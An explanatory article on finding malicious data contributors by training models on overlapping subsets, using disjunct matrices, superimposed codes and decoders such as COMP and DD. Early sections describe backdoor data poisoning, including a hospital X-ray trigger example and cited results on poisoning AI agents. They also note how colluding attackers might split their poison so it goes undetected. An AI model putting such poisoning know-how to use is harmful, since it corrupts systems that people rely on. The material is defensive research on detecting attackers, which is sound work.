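# Finding malicious data contributors with group testing: superimposed codes and disjunct matrices

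## The problem: many contributors, a few attackers, and models trained on subsets

Group testing is a way of finding a few bad items in a large collection by testing pools of items instead of testing each item alone. It began with blood samples in the 1940s. Machine learning researchers have since applied it to training data from several contributors, a few of whom may have tampered with their data. To find them, the operator trains several models, each on data from a different subset of contributors, and checks which models misbehave. If the subsets follow a suitable plan, the pattern of misbehaviour identifies who tampered. Mathematicians call these plans superimposed codes, or disjunct and separable matrices.

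### A backdoor among twelve hospitals

Suppose twelve hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train one classifier, which sorts images into "pneumonia" and "healthy". Eleven of the hospitals are honest. The twelfth takes some of its pneumonia images, puts a small grey square in the corner of each, labels them "healthy" and sends them in with the rest. The finished classifier works normally on ordinary X-rays, but it labels a pneumonia image "healthy" if there is a grey square in the corner.

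This is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines backdoor poisoning as the kind that makes a model misclassify any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. The backdoor is the learned behaviour, and the grey square is its trigger. BadNets, the first published backdoor attack, worked in the same way in 2017, adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. Later attackers used subtler triggers, such as natural-looking reflections in a photograph or sunglasses worn in front of a face recognition system.

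The hospitals might prefer not to hand over patient records. In federated learning, contributors keep their data, train on it locally and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker can poison its local data or alter the update itself.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning a small fraction of its training data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes experiments that did this to AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools. In one setting, with 100 poisoned samples (2.5% of the training data), the attack succeeded 97% of the time. The backdoored agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so measuring performance on those tasks would not have exposed them.

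Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, since an attacker needs some control over training. One case that NIST lists resembles the hospital story. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal threat intelligence service to misclassify the family.

### Why the finished model does not reveal who did it

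Some tools for examining a trained model try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably flips the model's answers. Others compare the model with known clean and backdoored ones. NIST notes that these methods generally assume a fixed trigger pattern, and that one of them requires training thousands of auxiliary models. Even if they worked perfectly, the operator would learn only that the classifier has a backdoor and that a grey square triggers it. The operator still couldn't tell which of the twelve hospitals planted it, because all their data went into the same set of parameters and the square would look the same whichever hospital was responsible.

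Tracing the source is a separate task that often arises late. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) assume that the defences used during training have failed, the poisoned model is already in service, and somebody has noticed an input that it gets suspiciously wrong. They found that defences during training did poorly when there were many attackers or when contributors' data differed greatly. Their method scores each contributor by its influence on the wrong answer, but they note that honest contributors who hold many examples of the attacker's chosen label score high too. In the X-ray case, a screening clinic with mostly healthy patients would look guilty of pushing the model towards "healthy". They therefore add a second score to distinguish such contributors from attackers.

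A crude way to find the attacker is to train a separate model on each of the twelve hospitals' data and test each model on the suspicious X-ray. The model that misclassifies it was trained on the attacker's data. However, with separate models, the hospitals no longer benefit from each other's data.

Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared jointly trained models with single-hospital ones at 21 Brazilian hospitals with 17,022 patients. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as at higher risk than one who survived (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Joint training raised AUC by an average of 0.06 for a small neural network and 0.05 for a random forest, but by almost nothing for logistic regression. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.37 with the random forest,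 though the margin of error was very wide (0.09 to 0.63). At the two largest, the local neural network and local logistic regression were slightly better than the joint ones, and at most hospitals the difference was within the margin of error. So pooling helps small contributors a lot but large ones rather little, at least for this kind of task.

A compromise is to split the contributors into groups that do not overlap and train one model per group. Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021), who first applied superimposed codes to backdoored classifiers in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning*, object that this still loses most of the benefit of pooling data. If the models vote on each answer, and the clean models must outvote those corrupted by k attackers, each model can use at most 1/(2k + 1) of the data, which is a third for one attacker and a fifth for two. Separate groups also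 make it hard to identify an attacker. With three groups of four hospitals, one backdoored model leaves four suspects, three of them innocent. The only way to narrow this down without overlapping the groups is to shrink them until each hospital is alone again.

### From pooled blood to pooled data

Pooled testing goes back to Dorfman's *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (1943). The United States was screening every military draftee for syphilis, with one laboratory analysis per man. Dorfman proposed mixing the blood of, say, five men and analysing the mixture. A negative result clears all five. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately.

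If a share p of the men carry the infection and each pool holds g men, the expected number of analyses per man is

1/g + 1 − (1 − p)^g.

The first term counts the pooled tests, and the rest is the probability that a pool is positive and its members need retesting. At a prevalence of 1%, pools of eleven require about 20% as many tests as individual testing. At 15%, the best pool size requires 72% as many, and at 30% it saves only 1%. Dorfman concluded that pooling helps only when infection is rare and testing a group is cheaper than testing its members one at a time.

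Training data meets the first condition, rarity, when attackers are few. It meets the second less closely, because training on six hospitals' records generally takes more computation than training on one hospital's. Pooling may therefore not reduce the total training computation compared with training one model per contributor. It does reduce the number of models that the operator has to store and run, and each model learns from more data, a consideration that does not arise with blood samples.

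Dorfman's procedure is adaptive because the second round of tests depends on the results of the first. In non-adaptive group testing, the tester fixes every pool before seeing any result. *Group Testing*, a survey by Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), points out that the tester can then run all the tests in parallel. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments*, by D'yachkov, Macula and colleagues (2001), says that researchers in molecular biology prefer to finish in one round because each round of experiments is expensive.

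Fixed pools have a further advantage when each test requires a trained model. Dorfman could retest people because one blood sample was enough for both tests. Testing for a backdoor means showing a model the trigger, and the operator may not come across the trigger until months after training. An adaptive procedure would then have to train new models on data that the operator may no longer hold. In federated learning the operator never held the data, and an attacker who hears of an investigation could supply clean data the second time. With a non-adaptive design all the models already exist, so the operator can run a suspicious input through each of them and compare the outputs. Someone still has to notice that input first, which Jia and colleagues treat as a separate problem for human review or an automatic detector.

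### The assignment matrix and the OR rule

Let n be the number of contributors and m the number of models. The plan is a table of 0s and 1s with a row for each model and a column for each contributor. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if model i learns from contributor j's data, and 0 if it does not. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, who apply group testing to federated learning, call this table the assignment matrix. Here is a small one, for four contributors and three models:

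| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number of 1s in a row is the row weight r. Each model here has r = 2, so it uses r/n = 1/2 of the contributors. If a separate model were trained for each contributor, each would use only a quarter.

Write xⱼ = 1 if contributor j is an attacker and xⱼ = 0 if not, and write yᵢ = 1 if model i misbehaves when it meets the trigger. The operator sees y and wants x. The usual assumption linking them is that a model misbehaves exactly when at least one attacker is among its contributors. In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or",

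yᵢ = (aᵢ₁ ∧ x₁) ∨ (aᵢ₂ ∧ x₂) ∨ … ∨ (aᵢₙ ∧ xₙ).

This is the OR rule. Put differently, the output vector y is the entry-by-entry OR of the attackers' columns.

With a single attacker, y is that attacker's column. If A is the attacker, models 1 and 2 misbehave and model 3 does not, so y = (1, 1, 0). Similarly, y is (0, 1, 1) for B, (1, 0, 0) for C and (0, 0, 1) for D. The four patterns differ, so three models are enough to identify one attacker among four contributors.

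This method can fail if there may be two attackers. Suppose the operator again sees (1, 1, 0). Model 3 behaved well, which clears B and D. Model 2 misbehaved, and with B cleared, only A can explain it, so A is guilty. But C took part only in model 1, which A corrupted anyway. The outputs are the same whether or not C is guilty, because A's column covers C's, meaning it has a 1 in every row where C's does. Disjunct matrices rule out this kind of covering, and separable ones guarantee that different sets of attackers, up to a chosen size k, produce different outputs. If A and B are both attackers, all three models misbehave and nobody is cleared.

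The hand calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the operator can tell a wrong answer from a right one, though the backdoor tracking codes of Qiao and colleagues remove this requirement. The second is that clean models do not make the same mistake by accident. The third is that one attacker is enough to corrupt a model, however many honest contributors share it. Dorfman could rely on the equivalent for blood because syphilis tests stayed positive even at great dilutions. Qiao and colleagues explicitly assume that if a backdoor takes hold in a model trained on everyone's data, it will also take hold in a model trained on any subset that includes the attacker's data.

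This seems plausible for a single attacker, since the poisoned samples make up a larger share of a smaller pool. Attackers who cooperate are more worrying. In the experiments of *Malice in Agentland*, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. Two contributors who each supplied half of the necessary poison might therefore corrupt a model trained on both their data but not a model trained on only one's, which would break the OR rule.

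### Attackers found and innocents accused

A true positive is an attacker whom the procedure accuses, and a false positive is an innocent contributor whom it accuses. Given the output (1, 1, 0) above, an operator must risk either a false positive or a missed attacker. Accusing everyone who has not been cleared means naming A and C, which catches both if both are guilty but wrongs C if A acted alone. If the operator instead accuses only those proven guilty, they name just A, which avoids false positives but misses C if C was an accomplice.

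Both mistakes damage the model. Xhemrishi and colleagues remove the accused contributors and continue training with the rest, so a missed attacker goes on poisoning the model, while a false accusation removes good data. They also note that in the extreme case where every group tests positive, their method flags every contributor, including the honest ones. A false accusation may harm the accused contributor more than the lost data suggests. If a small hospital were expelled from the Brazilian network and also lost access to the joint model, it would have only the data from its own 86 or so patients, and it would be suspected of sabotage. How to weigh that harm against a backdoor left in a diagnostic tool depends on the application, not on the choice of matrix.

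Proofs can establish which matrix designs identify up to k attackers and how many models they need, provided that the OR rule holds or fails in some specified way. Experiments replace the ideal tests with trained models and count the true and false positives. The OR rule is an empirical claim about training. The evidence on it comes from measurements of how much poison a model can absorb before the backdoor appears, and from experiments with other tracing methods that do not rely on the rule.

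## Worst-case proofs: when the pattern of outputs identifies the attackers

If the OR rule holds exactly, whether the operator can identify the attackers depends only on the assignment matrix, so a proof can settle it. A worst-case proof covers every possible set of up to k attackers. Aldridge and colleagues mention that such guarantees hold even if an adversary studies the matrix before choosing which items will be defective. This fits poisoning well, since someone who has seen the training plan and wants to corrupt two hospitals gains nothing by choosing the pair carefully.

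### Nine models for twelve hospitals

Take the twelve hospitals again, call them A to L, and suppose that at most two of them are attackers. The operator trains nine models, numbered here in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Each hospital supplies data to three models that lie on a line. The lines are the rows, the columns and six diagonals. A diagonal that leaves the square on one side re-enters on the opposite side.

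| Direction | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | A: 1, 2, 3 | B: 4, 5, 6 | C: 7, 8, 9 |
| Columns | D: 1, 4, 7 | E: 2, 5, 8 | F: 3, 6, 9 |
| Falling diagonals | G: 1, 5, 9 | H: 2, 6, 7 | I: 3, 4, 8 |
| Rising diagonals | J: 3, 5, 7 | K: 1, 6, 8 | L: 2, 4, 9 |

Mathematicians call this arrangement the affine plane of order 3. It has nine points (the models) and twelve lines (the hospitals). Two lines in different directions meet in exactly one point, and parallel lines never meet, so any two hospitals share at most one model. Each model lies on one line in each of the four directions, so it is trained on data from four hospitals. Model 1, for example, uses data from A, D, G and K. Each model therefore uses a third of the contributors, whereas a separate model for each hospital would use a twelfth.

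Suppose A and E are the attackers. Models 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 misbehave, and models 4, 6, 7 and 9 are clean. Model 4 clears B, D, I and L. Model 6 also clears F, H and K, model 7 adds C and J, and model 9 adds G. These four models clear ten hospitals in total, leaving only A and E.

Any other pair of attackers could have been identified the same way. An innocent hospital takes part in three models and shares at most one of them with each attacker. Two attackers can therefore corrupt at most two of its models, leaving at least one clean model, which shows that the hospital is innocent. *Cover-Free Families on Graphs* (Parida and Moura, 2026) gives nine as the smallest possible number of models for twelve contributors and two attackers.

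### Separable and disjunct matrices

The argument about shared models shows that the matrix is 2-disjunct. A matrix is k-disjunct if no k columns together cover another column, so k attackers can never corrupt every model that an innocent contributor is in. Fewer than k attackers can't either, because removing a column from an OR never makes it cover more.

A weaker condition is enough to identify the attackers in principle. A matrix is separable up to k if any two different sets of at most k columns have different ORs. For a single attacker, this means that no column is all zeros and no two columns are identical. Qiao and colleagues require the same of their codes for tracing one attacker.

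Both conditions come from *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes* (1964). Kautz and Singleton were working on document retrieval. Each document had a short list of descriptors, typically 5 to 15, and each descriptor had a binary code word. The document's card had notches along one edge representing the bitwise OR of its descriptors' code words. To search for a descriptor, the user rested the stack of cards on small bars, raised at the positions where that descriptor's code word had a 1. Cards with notches at all those positions stayed in place, and the bars lifted the rest.

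Sometimes a card had all the right notches by accident, because other descriptors had together supplied them. Librarians called this a false drop. Existing systems chose code words at random and accepted a few false drops, but Kautz and Singleton wanted to guarantee there would be none. If descriptors are contributors, notch positions are models and a document is a set of attackers, then a false drop is a false positive, an innocent contributor whose models all misbehave because of the attackers. Kautz and Singleton called a k-disjunct matrix a "zero-false-drop" code of order k. They called a matrix that is separable up to k "uniquely decipherable", since a reader could work back from the card to the descriptors.

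Other fields have since renamed these objects. "Superimposed code" can mean the columns of either kind of matrix. A "cover-free family" is a disjunct matrix described as a collection of sets. Each contributor's set is the list of models they are in, and no contributor's list lies entirely inside the combined lists of k others. The term "disjunct design" can mislead, because D'yachkov and colleagues use it for a matrix that is only separable.

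The two conditions are close relatives. In symbols,

k-disjunct ⇒ separable up to k ⇒ (k − 1)-disjunct.

To prove the first implication, let S and T be different sets of at most k columns each. At least one set contains a column that the other lacks; say column j is in S but not in T. Because the matrix is k-disjunct, the columns of T do not cover j, so some row has a 1 in column j and a 0 in every column of T. The OR of S is 1 in that row and the OR of T is 0, so the two ORs differ.

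For the second, suppose that a set T of k − 1 columns covered some other column j. Adding j to T would leave the OR unchanged, so T and T ∪ {j} would be two different sets of at most k columns with the same OR, which contradicts separability up to k.

The converse of each implication is false. The nine-model matrix is 2-disjunct but not separable up to 3, as the example with three attackers will show. Kautz and Singleton give a small counterexample to the other converse, with four models and three contributors. P is in models 1 and 2, Q is in models 3 and 4, and R is in models 2 and 3. The six possible ORs of one or two columns all differ, so the matrix is separable up to 2. But P and Q together cover R, so it is not 2-disjunct.

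A third condition applies when the operator knows the exact number of attackers. A matrix is k-separable, in Aldridge and colleagues' strict sense, if any two different sets of exactly k columns have different ORs. (Some papers use the same word for sets of up to k.) Chen and Hwang (2007), in *Exploring the missing link among d-separable, d-separable and d-disjunct matrices*, note that a k-disjunct matrix stays k-separable if any one row is removed. If S and T are different sets of k columns, each contains a column that the other lacks. The matrix therefore has a row where only the OR of S is 1 and another where only the OR of T is 1, so removing one row still leaves a row that distinguishes them. If the operator of the nine-model design knew that there were exactly two attackers, any eight of the models would be enough to identify them.

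Chen and Hwang's main result goes the opposite way, from separable to disjunct. If a matrix is 2k-separable, adding at most one row makes it k-disjunct. For every column C that some set S of k others covers, the new row has a 1 at C and 0s throughout S. This fails only if some column must have both a 1 and a 0, meaning that a column C covered by S also belongs to a set S′ that covers another column C′. In that case, removing C from the union of S, S′ and {C′} does not change the union's OR, because S still covers C. Removing C′ instead does not change it either, because S′ covers C′. The two resulting sets are different but have the same OR and the same size, at most 2k, which is impossible in a 2k-separable matrix.

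### Decoding by elimination

With a matrix that is only separable, the obvious way to decode is to compare the outputs with the OR of every possible set of suspects. For twelve hospitals and at most two attackers there are 79 such sets, counting the empty one, so a computer finishes at once. For a thousand contributors and five attackers there are more than eight trillion. D'yachkov and colleagues contrast this exhaustive search with what a disjunct matrix allows, which is one simple check per contributor. The check is the elimination used above on A and E, known as COMP (short for combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit, after a related method in signal processing):

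1. List the clean models.
2. Clear every contributor who took part in at least one of them.
3. Accuse everyone else.

COMP looks at each entry of the matrix at most once, so it takes on the order of mn steps, according to *Combinatorial Group Testing in Presence of Deletions* (2023). Chen, Hwang and Li (2006) wrote in *Bounding the Number of Columns Which Appear Only in Positive Pools* that only brute-force decoding was known for separable matrices in general, and they found structure in the matrices that shortens the search. *Improved Combinatorial Group Testing Algorithms for Real-World Problem Sizes* reports that some particular separable matrices do have fast decoders, and that separable matrices can generally use fewer rows than disjunct ones.

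Speed hardly matters for a dozen hospitals, but there is another reason to prefer a disjunct matrix. In Kautz and Singleton's four-model example, suppose that P and Q are guilty. All four models misbehave, so COMP cannot clear any hospital and flags R too. A search over sets of at most two finds only P and Q. But P, Q and R acting together would have produced the same outputs, so the search clears R only because it assumes there were at most two attackers. In the nine-model design, each innocent hospital's data was used in a clean model, which would be evidence of its innocence however many attackers there were.

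Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson introduced a more cautious decoder in *Group testing algorithms* (2013). It is called DD, for definite defectives:

1. Clear contributors exactly as COMP does, and call the rest suspects.
2. Count the suspects in each misbehaving model.
3. If a misbehaving model has only one suspect, accuse that contributor.
4. Accuse nobody else.

When A and E are guilty, DD finds that A is the only suspect in models 1 and 3, and E is the only suspect in models 5 and 8. Both are suspects in model 2, so DD can't identify either one from that model, but it has already identified both from the other four.

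If the OR rule holds, every model that contains an attacker misbehaves, so no clean model can clear an attacker and COMP never misses one. DD never labels an innocent contributor an attacker, because a misbehaving model must contain an attacker and all attackers remain suspects, so if the model has only one suspect, that suspect is an attacker. Neither argument depends on k or disjunctness, so both guarantees hold for any matrix and any number of attackers.

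A set of contributors is an explanation, or "satisfying set" in the group testing literature, if attacks by exactly those contributors would have produced the observed outputs. Aldridge and colleagues prove that COMP's list is the largest explanation and contains all the others, so it includes everyone who could be guilty. DD accuses exactly those who must be guilty, meaning the contributors who appear in every explanation. If a suspect on COMP's list is never the only suspect in a misbehaving model, the other suspects form an explanation without it, so DD does not accuse it. The true set of attackers always includes everyone DD accuses and no one outside COMP's list.

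With a k-disjunct matrix, the two lists are the same whenever there are at most k attackers. Every innocent contributor is in a clean model, so only attackers remain as suspects. The other attackers cannot cover an attacker's column, so each attacker is also in some model with no other attacker, where DD identifies it as the only remaining suspect. With other matrices, or more than k attackers, the lists can differ. Tran and Scarlett (2026), in *Improved Constants in the Kautz–Singleton Construction for Probabilistic Group Testing*, remark that either guarantee may be preferable, depending on the application.

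### Three attackers in a design built for two

If the attackers in the nine-model design are the three hospitals A, B and C, whose lines are parallel, their data reaches all nine models and every model misbehaves. COMP flags all twelve hospitals, and DD flags none because every model has four suspects. The three hospitals in any of the four directions would produce the same result, so even an operator who knew there were exactly three attackers couldn't tell which of the four trios was responsible.

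Suppose instead that the attackers are B, E and G, whose lines all pass through model 5. Seven models misbehave, and only models 3 and 7 are clean. Those two clear A, C, D, F, H, I and J, so COMP flags the other five hospitals, which are the three attackers and the innocent K and L. DD again flags nobody, because every misbehaving model still has at least two suspects. For instance, model 1 has G and K, and model 2 has E and L.

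Four trios could explain these outputs: B, E and G; B, K and L; E, K and L; and G, K and L. No pair could. Choosing the smallest group that explains the outputs, a natural rule when attackers are rare, therefore leaves a four-way tie. K and L each appear in three of the four trios, while the real attackers, B, E and G, each appear in only two. If all trios were equally likely beforehand, K and L would each have a 75% chance of being guilty, against 50% for each of the others. Expelling K and L would be a sensible choice given those odds, but in this case it would remove two innocent hospitals and keep all three attackers.

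These are not rare accidents. There are 220 ways to choose three hospitals out of twelve, and they fall into four kinds:

| Lines of the three attackers | Number of trios | Misbehaving models | COMP accuses | DD accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parallel | 4 | 9 | all 12 hospitals | nobody |
| All through one model | 36 | 7 | 3 attackers, 2 innocents | nobody |
| Two parallel, one crossing them | 108 | 7 | 3 attackers, 2 innocents | nobody |
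| A triangle (each pair meets in a different model) | 72 | 6 | 3 attackers | 3 attackers |

About a third of attacker trios still decode perfectly, although the design guarantees this only for up to two attackers. For the remaining trios, COMP flags innocent hospitals along with all three attackers, while DD flags no hospitals at all.

At least the operator gets a warning. With at most k attackers and a k-disjunct matrix, COMP's list contains exactly the attackers, so it has at most k names. If the list is longer and the OR rule holds, there must be more than k attackers. In the nine-model design, two attackers corrupt five models if their lines meet and six if they are parallel, so seven or more misbehaving models mean that the limit was too low. The warning does not show which of the five suspects to remove. If the operator still has the data, separate models for those five would show which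 are attackers, but that is a second round of testing, with the difficulties that non-adaptive designs are meant to avoid.

### Larger designs from polynomials

To build bigger matrices, Kautz and Singleton started from a count that generalizes the argument for the twelve hospitals. If every contributor is in at least w models and any two contributors share at most λ models, then k attackers can corrupt at most kλ of an innocent contributor's models. The matrix is therefore k-disjunct whenever w ≥ kλ + 1. Indyk, Ngo and Rudra state this as a lemma in *Efficiently Decodable Non-adaptive Group Testing*. The nine-model design has w = 3 and λ = 1, so it is 2-disjunct.

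The designer therefore needs many columns that overlap very little. Error-correcting codes provide them, because their code words differ in many positions so that a receiver can tell them apart despite errors. Kautz and Singleton's best-known construction uses Reed–Solomon codes, in which each code word is the list of a polynomial's values at several fixed points.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. When q is prime, the numbers 0 to q − 1 form a field if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by q. For example, with q = 5, each of 25 contributors gets a different polynomial f(x) = ux + v, where u and v are between 0 and 4. Each polynomial is evaluated at x = 0, 1 and 2. There is one model for every pair (x, y) of a point and a possible value, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 models. A contributor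 takes part in model (x, y) exactly when f(x) = y.

For example, the contributor with f(x) = 2x + 1 gets the values 1, 3 and 5, and 5 becomes 0, so it joins models (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 0). The contributor with f(x) = x + 3 gets 3, 4 and 0, so it joins (0, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 0). The two share only model (2, 0). Two different lines agree in at most one point, in this arithmetic as in ordinary algebra, so no two contributors share more than one model. With w = 3 and λ = 1, the matrix is again 2-disjunct.

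Polynomials of higher degree allow many more contributors. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d points, because their difference has at most d roots. So λ = d, and kd + 1 evaluation points are enough for k attackers, provided that the field has that many elements. The result is a k-disjunct matrix with q(kd + 1) models for q^(d+1) contributors, in which each model uses a share 1/q of them:

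| Field size q | Degree at most | Attackers k | Models | Contributors | Share used by each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 25 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 125 | 1/5 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 28 | 49 | 1/7 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 49 | 343 | 1/7 |

The top row is the hospital design without D, E and F. On its own it has no advantage over nine separate models, which would identify attackers among nine contributors just as well. The columns of the square correspond to x and the rows to y, so the nine other hospitals are the graphs of straight-line functions. D, E and F are the vertical lines, which are not graphs of functions. Kautz and Singleton print the nine code words and then add the missing three by hand, to show that the polynomial construction leaves room for more code words.

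The last column of the table would matter a good deal to an operator who pools data to get better models, though it would matter little to a blood laboratory. A contributor joins only one of the q models at each evaluation point, so with a large field, each model learns from a small share of the contributors. Kautz and Singleton saw this single 1 per block as inefficient for their own purposes, and one of their remedies, replacing each block of q models with a smaller disjunct matrix, also helps here.

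The nine-model matrix can serve as that block. Its columns A to L are numbered 0 to 11, and each of 144 contributors gets a different pair of numbers (i, j) from that range. There are three blocks of nine models each. A contributor takes the place of hospital i in the first block, hospital j in the second, and hospital i + j in the third (less 12 if the sum is 12 or more). Any two of these three numbers determine the pair, so two contributors can share a place in at most one block. With two attackers, an innocent contributor therefore has at least one block in which neither attacker shares its place, and the nine-model design guarantees it a clean model there.

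The resulting design uses 27 models to identify any two attackers among 144 contributors. Each model trains on 48 contributors, or a third of the total, the same fraction as with twelve hospitals. In the polynomial design with 25 models and 125 contributors, each model trains on only a fifth of them.

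## Proofs about how many models are needed

Each model either misbehaves or does not, so m models can produce at most 2^m different patterns of outputs. To identify up to k attackers with certainty, the operator needs a different pattern for every possible set of attackers. This gives the counting bound,

2^m ≥ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j contributors out of n. For twelve hospitals and at most two attackers, the right-hand side is 79. Six models give only 64 patterns, so at least seven are necessary. For large groups with few attackers, the bound is roughly k log₂(n/k) models.

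Aldridge and colleagues point out that the same count applies to adaptive testing. Accepting some mistakes does not help much either. If exactly k attackers are placed at random, no method using m models can identify them all with a probability above 2^m / C(n, k). With five models and two attackers among twelve hospitals, this limit is 32/66, slightly less than half.

For a single attacker, a simple design meets the counting bound. Each hospital gets a four-digit binary number from 1 to 12, and model i is trained on the hospitals whose i-th digit is 1. Reading each corrupted model as 1 and each clean model as 0 gives the attacker's number, and if all four models are clean, there is no attacker. Four models are enough for 15 contributors, and ten for 1,023.

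This matrix is separable up to 1 but not 1-disjunct, since hospital 12 (1100) covers hospital 8 (1000). In a 1-disjunct matrix, no contributor's list of models lies inside another's. By Sperner's theorem, which Parida and Moura use for this case, the largest such collection contains C(m, ⌊m/2⌋) lists, for instance all lists of half the models (rounded down). Twelve hospitals then need six models, and a thousand contributors need thirteen. Both kinds of design need only about log₂ n models.

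### Guarantees against any k attackers

With more attackers, the number of models needed grows roughly with the square of k. By an early bound, which Aldridge and colleagues trace to Bassalygo, a k-disjunct matrix with fewer models than contributors has at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 models. This bound follows from two facts that Shangguan and Ge (2015) use in their own proof in *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices*.

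If a contributor is in at most k models, one of those models must train on that contributor alone. Otherwise, picking one other contributor from each model would give at most k contributors who together cover all of the first contributor's models, which a k-disjunct matrix does not allow. Removing the contributor and that model still leaves fewer models than contributors. This step can be repeated until everyone left is in at least k + 1 models.

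Removing any one contributor and all of its models leaves a (k − 1)-disjunct matrix. If k − 1 of the remaining columns covered another column, then adding the removed contributor's column would give k columns that covered it in the original matrix, which is impossible because that matrix is k-disjunct. This step removes at least k + 1 models. Repeating it removes at least k more, then k − 1, and so on down to 1, so the original matrix has at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 models.

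This bound does not depend on n, but larger groups need more models. Later proofs show that m must be at least a constant times k² log n / log k. Aldridge and colleagues list constants of 1/8 from Ruszinkó, 1/4 from Füredi, and about 1/2 from D'yachkov and Rykov when k is large but stays fixed as n grows.

In the other direction, a random matrix shows that order k² log n models are enough. Put each contributor in each model with probability 1/(k + 1), independently. Given an innocent contributor and k attackers, a model clears the innocent one if it includes that contributor and none of the attackers, which happens with probability at least 1/(e(k + 1)). The chance that none of the m models does so is at most e^(−m/(e(k+1))). There are (k + 1)·C(n, k + 1) ways to choose the innocent contributor and the attackers, so some matrix works for all of them once m exceeds

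e(k + 1) ln[(k + 1)·C(n, k + 1)] ≈ e(k + 1)² ln n.

The argument shows that a suitable matrix exists but doesn't construct one. *Explicit Non-Adaptive Combinatorial Group Testing Schemes* (Porat and Rothschild, 2007) gives a fast procedure for constructing one. The procedure replaces the Reed–Solomon codes in the polynomial construction with other error-correcting codes, and chooses the entries of each code's defining matrix one at a time to keep the expected number of bad code words as low as possible. The resulting matrix needs on the order of k² log n models. The polynomial construction needs on the order of k² (log n / log k)², which is fewer when k grows like a power of n and more when k is much smaller.

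The best known upper and lower bounds on the number of models needed still differ by a factor of log k. The mathematician Ugo Vaccaro called closing this gap a central challenge in a talk summarized in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), and Mizunuma and Fujiwara (2026) report the same gap between the best known bounds in *Asymptotic Rate Bounds and Constructions for the Inclusive Variant of Disjunct Matrices*.

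These formulas are asymptotic, which means they describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they can mislead for small groups. For two attackers, Parida and Moura quote a lower bound of 3.106 log₂ n from a 1982 paper by Erdős, Frankl and Füredi. With twelve contributors, this formula gives more than eleven models, but nine are enough.

### When pooling needs fewer models than contributors

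Pooling needs fewer models than training one per contributor only if some k-disjunct matrix has fewer rows than columns. In 1985, Erdős, Frankl and Füredi conjectured that such a matrix must have at least (k + 1)² rows or, more weakly, that the smallest possible number of rows approaches k² as k grows.

They stated, without publishing a proof, that the stronger version holds for up to three attackers. Huang and Hwang proved it for four in 2001, and Chen and Hwang proved it for five in a 2007 paper on separable matrices. For general k, Shangguan and Ge raised Bassalygo's bound from about 0.5k² to about 0.86k².

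Two papers from October 2026 answered the question. Huang and Liu (2026), in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, proved a bound of k² + k + 2, which settles the weaker version. Their proof counts pairs of models. A pair is private to a contributor if that contributor is the only one in both models. If every contributor had at least k(k + 1)/2 private pairs and there were more contributors than models, the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of models would be too few unless m ≥ k² + k + 2. Some contributors have fewer private pairs, and most of the proof is about finding other pairs to make up the shortfall.

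Hu and Zhang (2026) then proved the full (k + 1)² bound in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*. They report using AI tools early on to help develop proofs. Their argument is short, and the nine-model design illustrates each step.

Each column is a list of m numbers, so if there are more columns than rows, the columns are linearly dependent. This means that there are two non-overlapping groups of contributors whose members can be given positive weights so that both groups have the same total weight in every model. In the nine-model design, the groups can be hospitals A, B and C (the rows of the square) and hospitals D, E and F (the columns of the square). Every weight can be 1 because every model trains on exactly one hospital from each group.

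Let A be a contributor from one group. Each of A's models includes at least one member of the other group, so that group's members together cover A's column. In a k-disjunct matrix, covering the column takes at least k + 1 members, and here it takes all three. For each of A's models x, let pₓ be the share of the other group's total weight held by its members in x. Hu and Zhang's main lemma is that if covering takes at least k + 1 members, then the sum of 1/pₓ over A's models is at least (k + 1)². For hospital A, each pₓ is 1/3, so the sum is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

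The lemma is easy to prove when no member of the other group has more than one model in common with A, but hard when larger overlaps are allowed. In the easy case, A must be in s ≥ k + 1 models. The s shares pₓ are positive and add up to at most 1, so their reciprocals add up to at least s².

To finish the proof, let a and b be the total weights of the two groups, with a ≥ b and A in the group with total a. Let Mₓ be the weight that each group has in model x, so that pₓ = Mₓ/b. We multiply the lemma's inequality for each contributor in A's group by that contributor's weight and add the results. The left side becomes a(k + 1)². On the right side, each model the groups use contributes b·Mₓ/Mₓ = b, for a total of at most bm. So m ≥ (k + 1)²·a/b ≥ (k + 1)².

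When k + 1 is a prime power (a prime, or a prime multiplied by itself some number of times), the affine plane of order k + 1 meets this bound exactly. It uses (k + 1)² models for (k + 1)² + (k + 1) contributors. A disjunct matrix stays disjunct when contributors are removed, so the same plane also works for slightly smaller groups.

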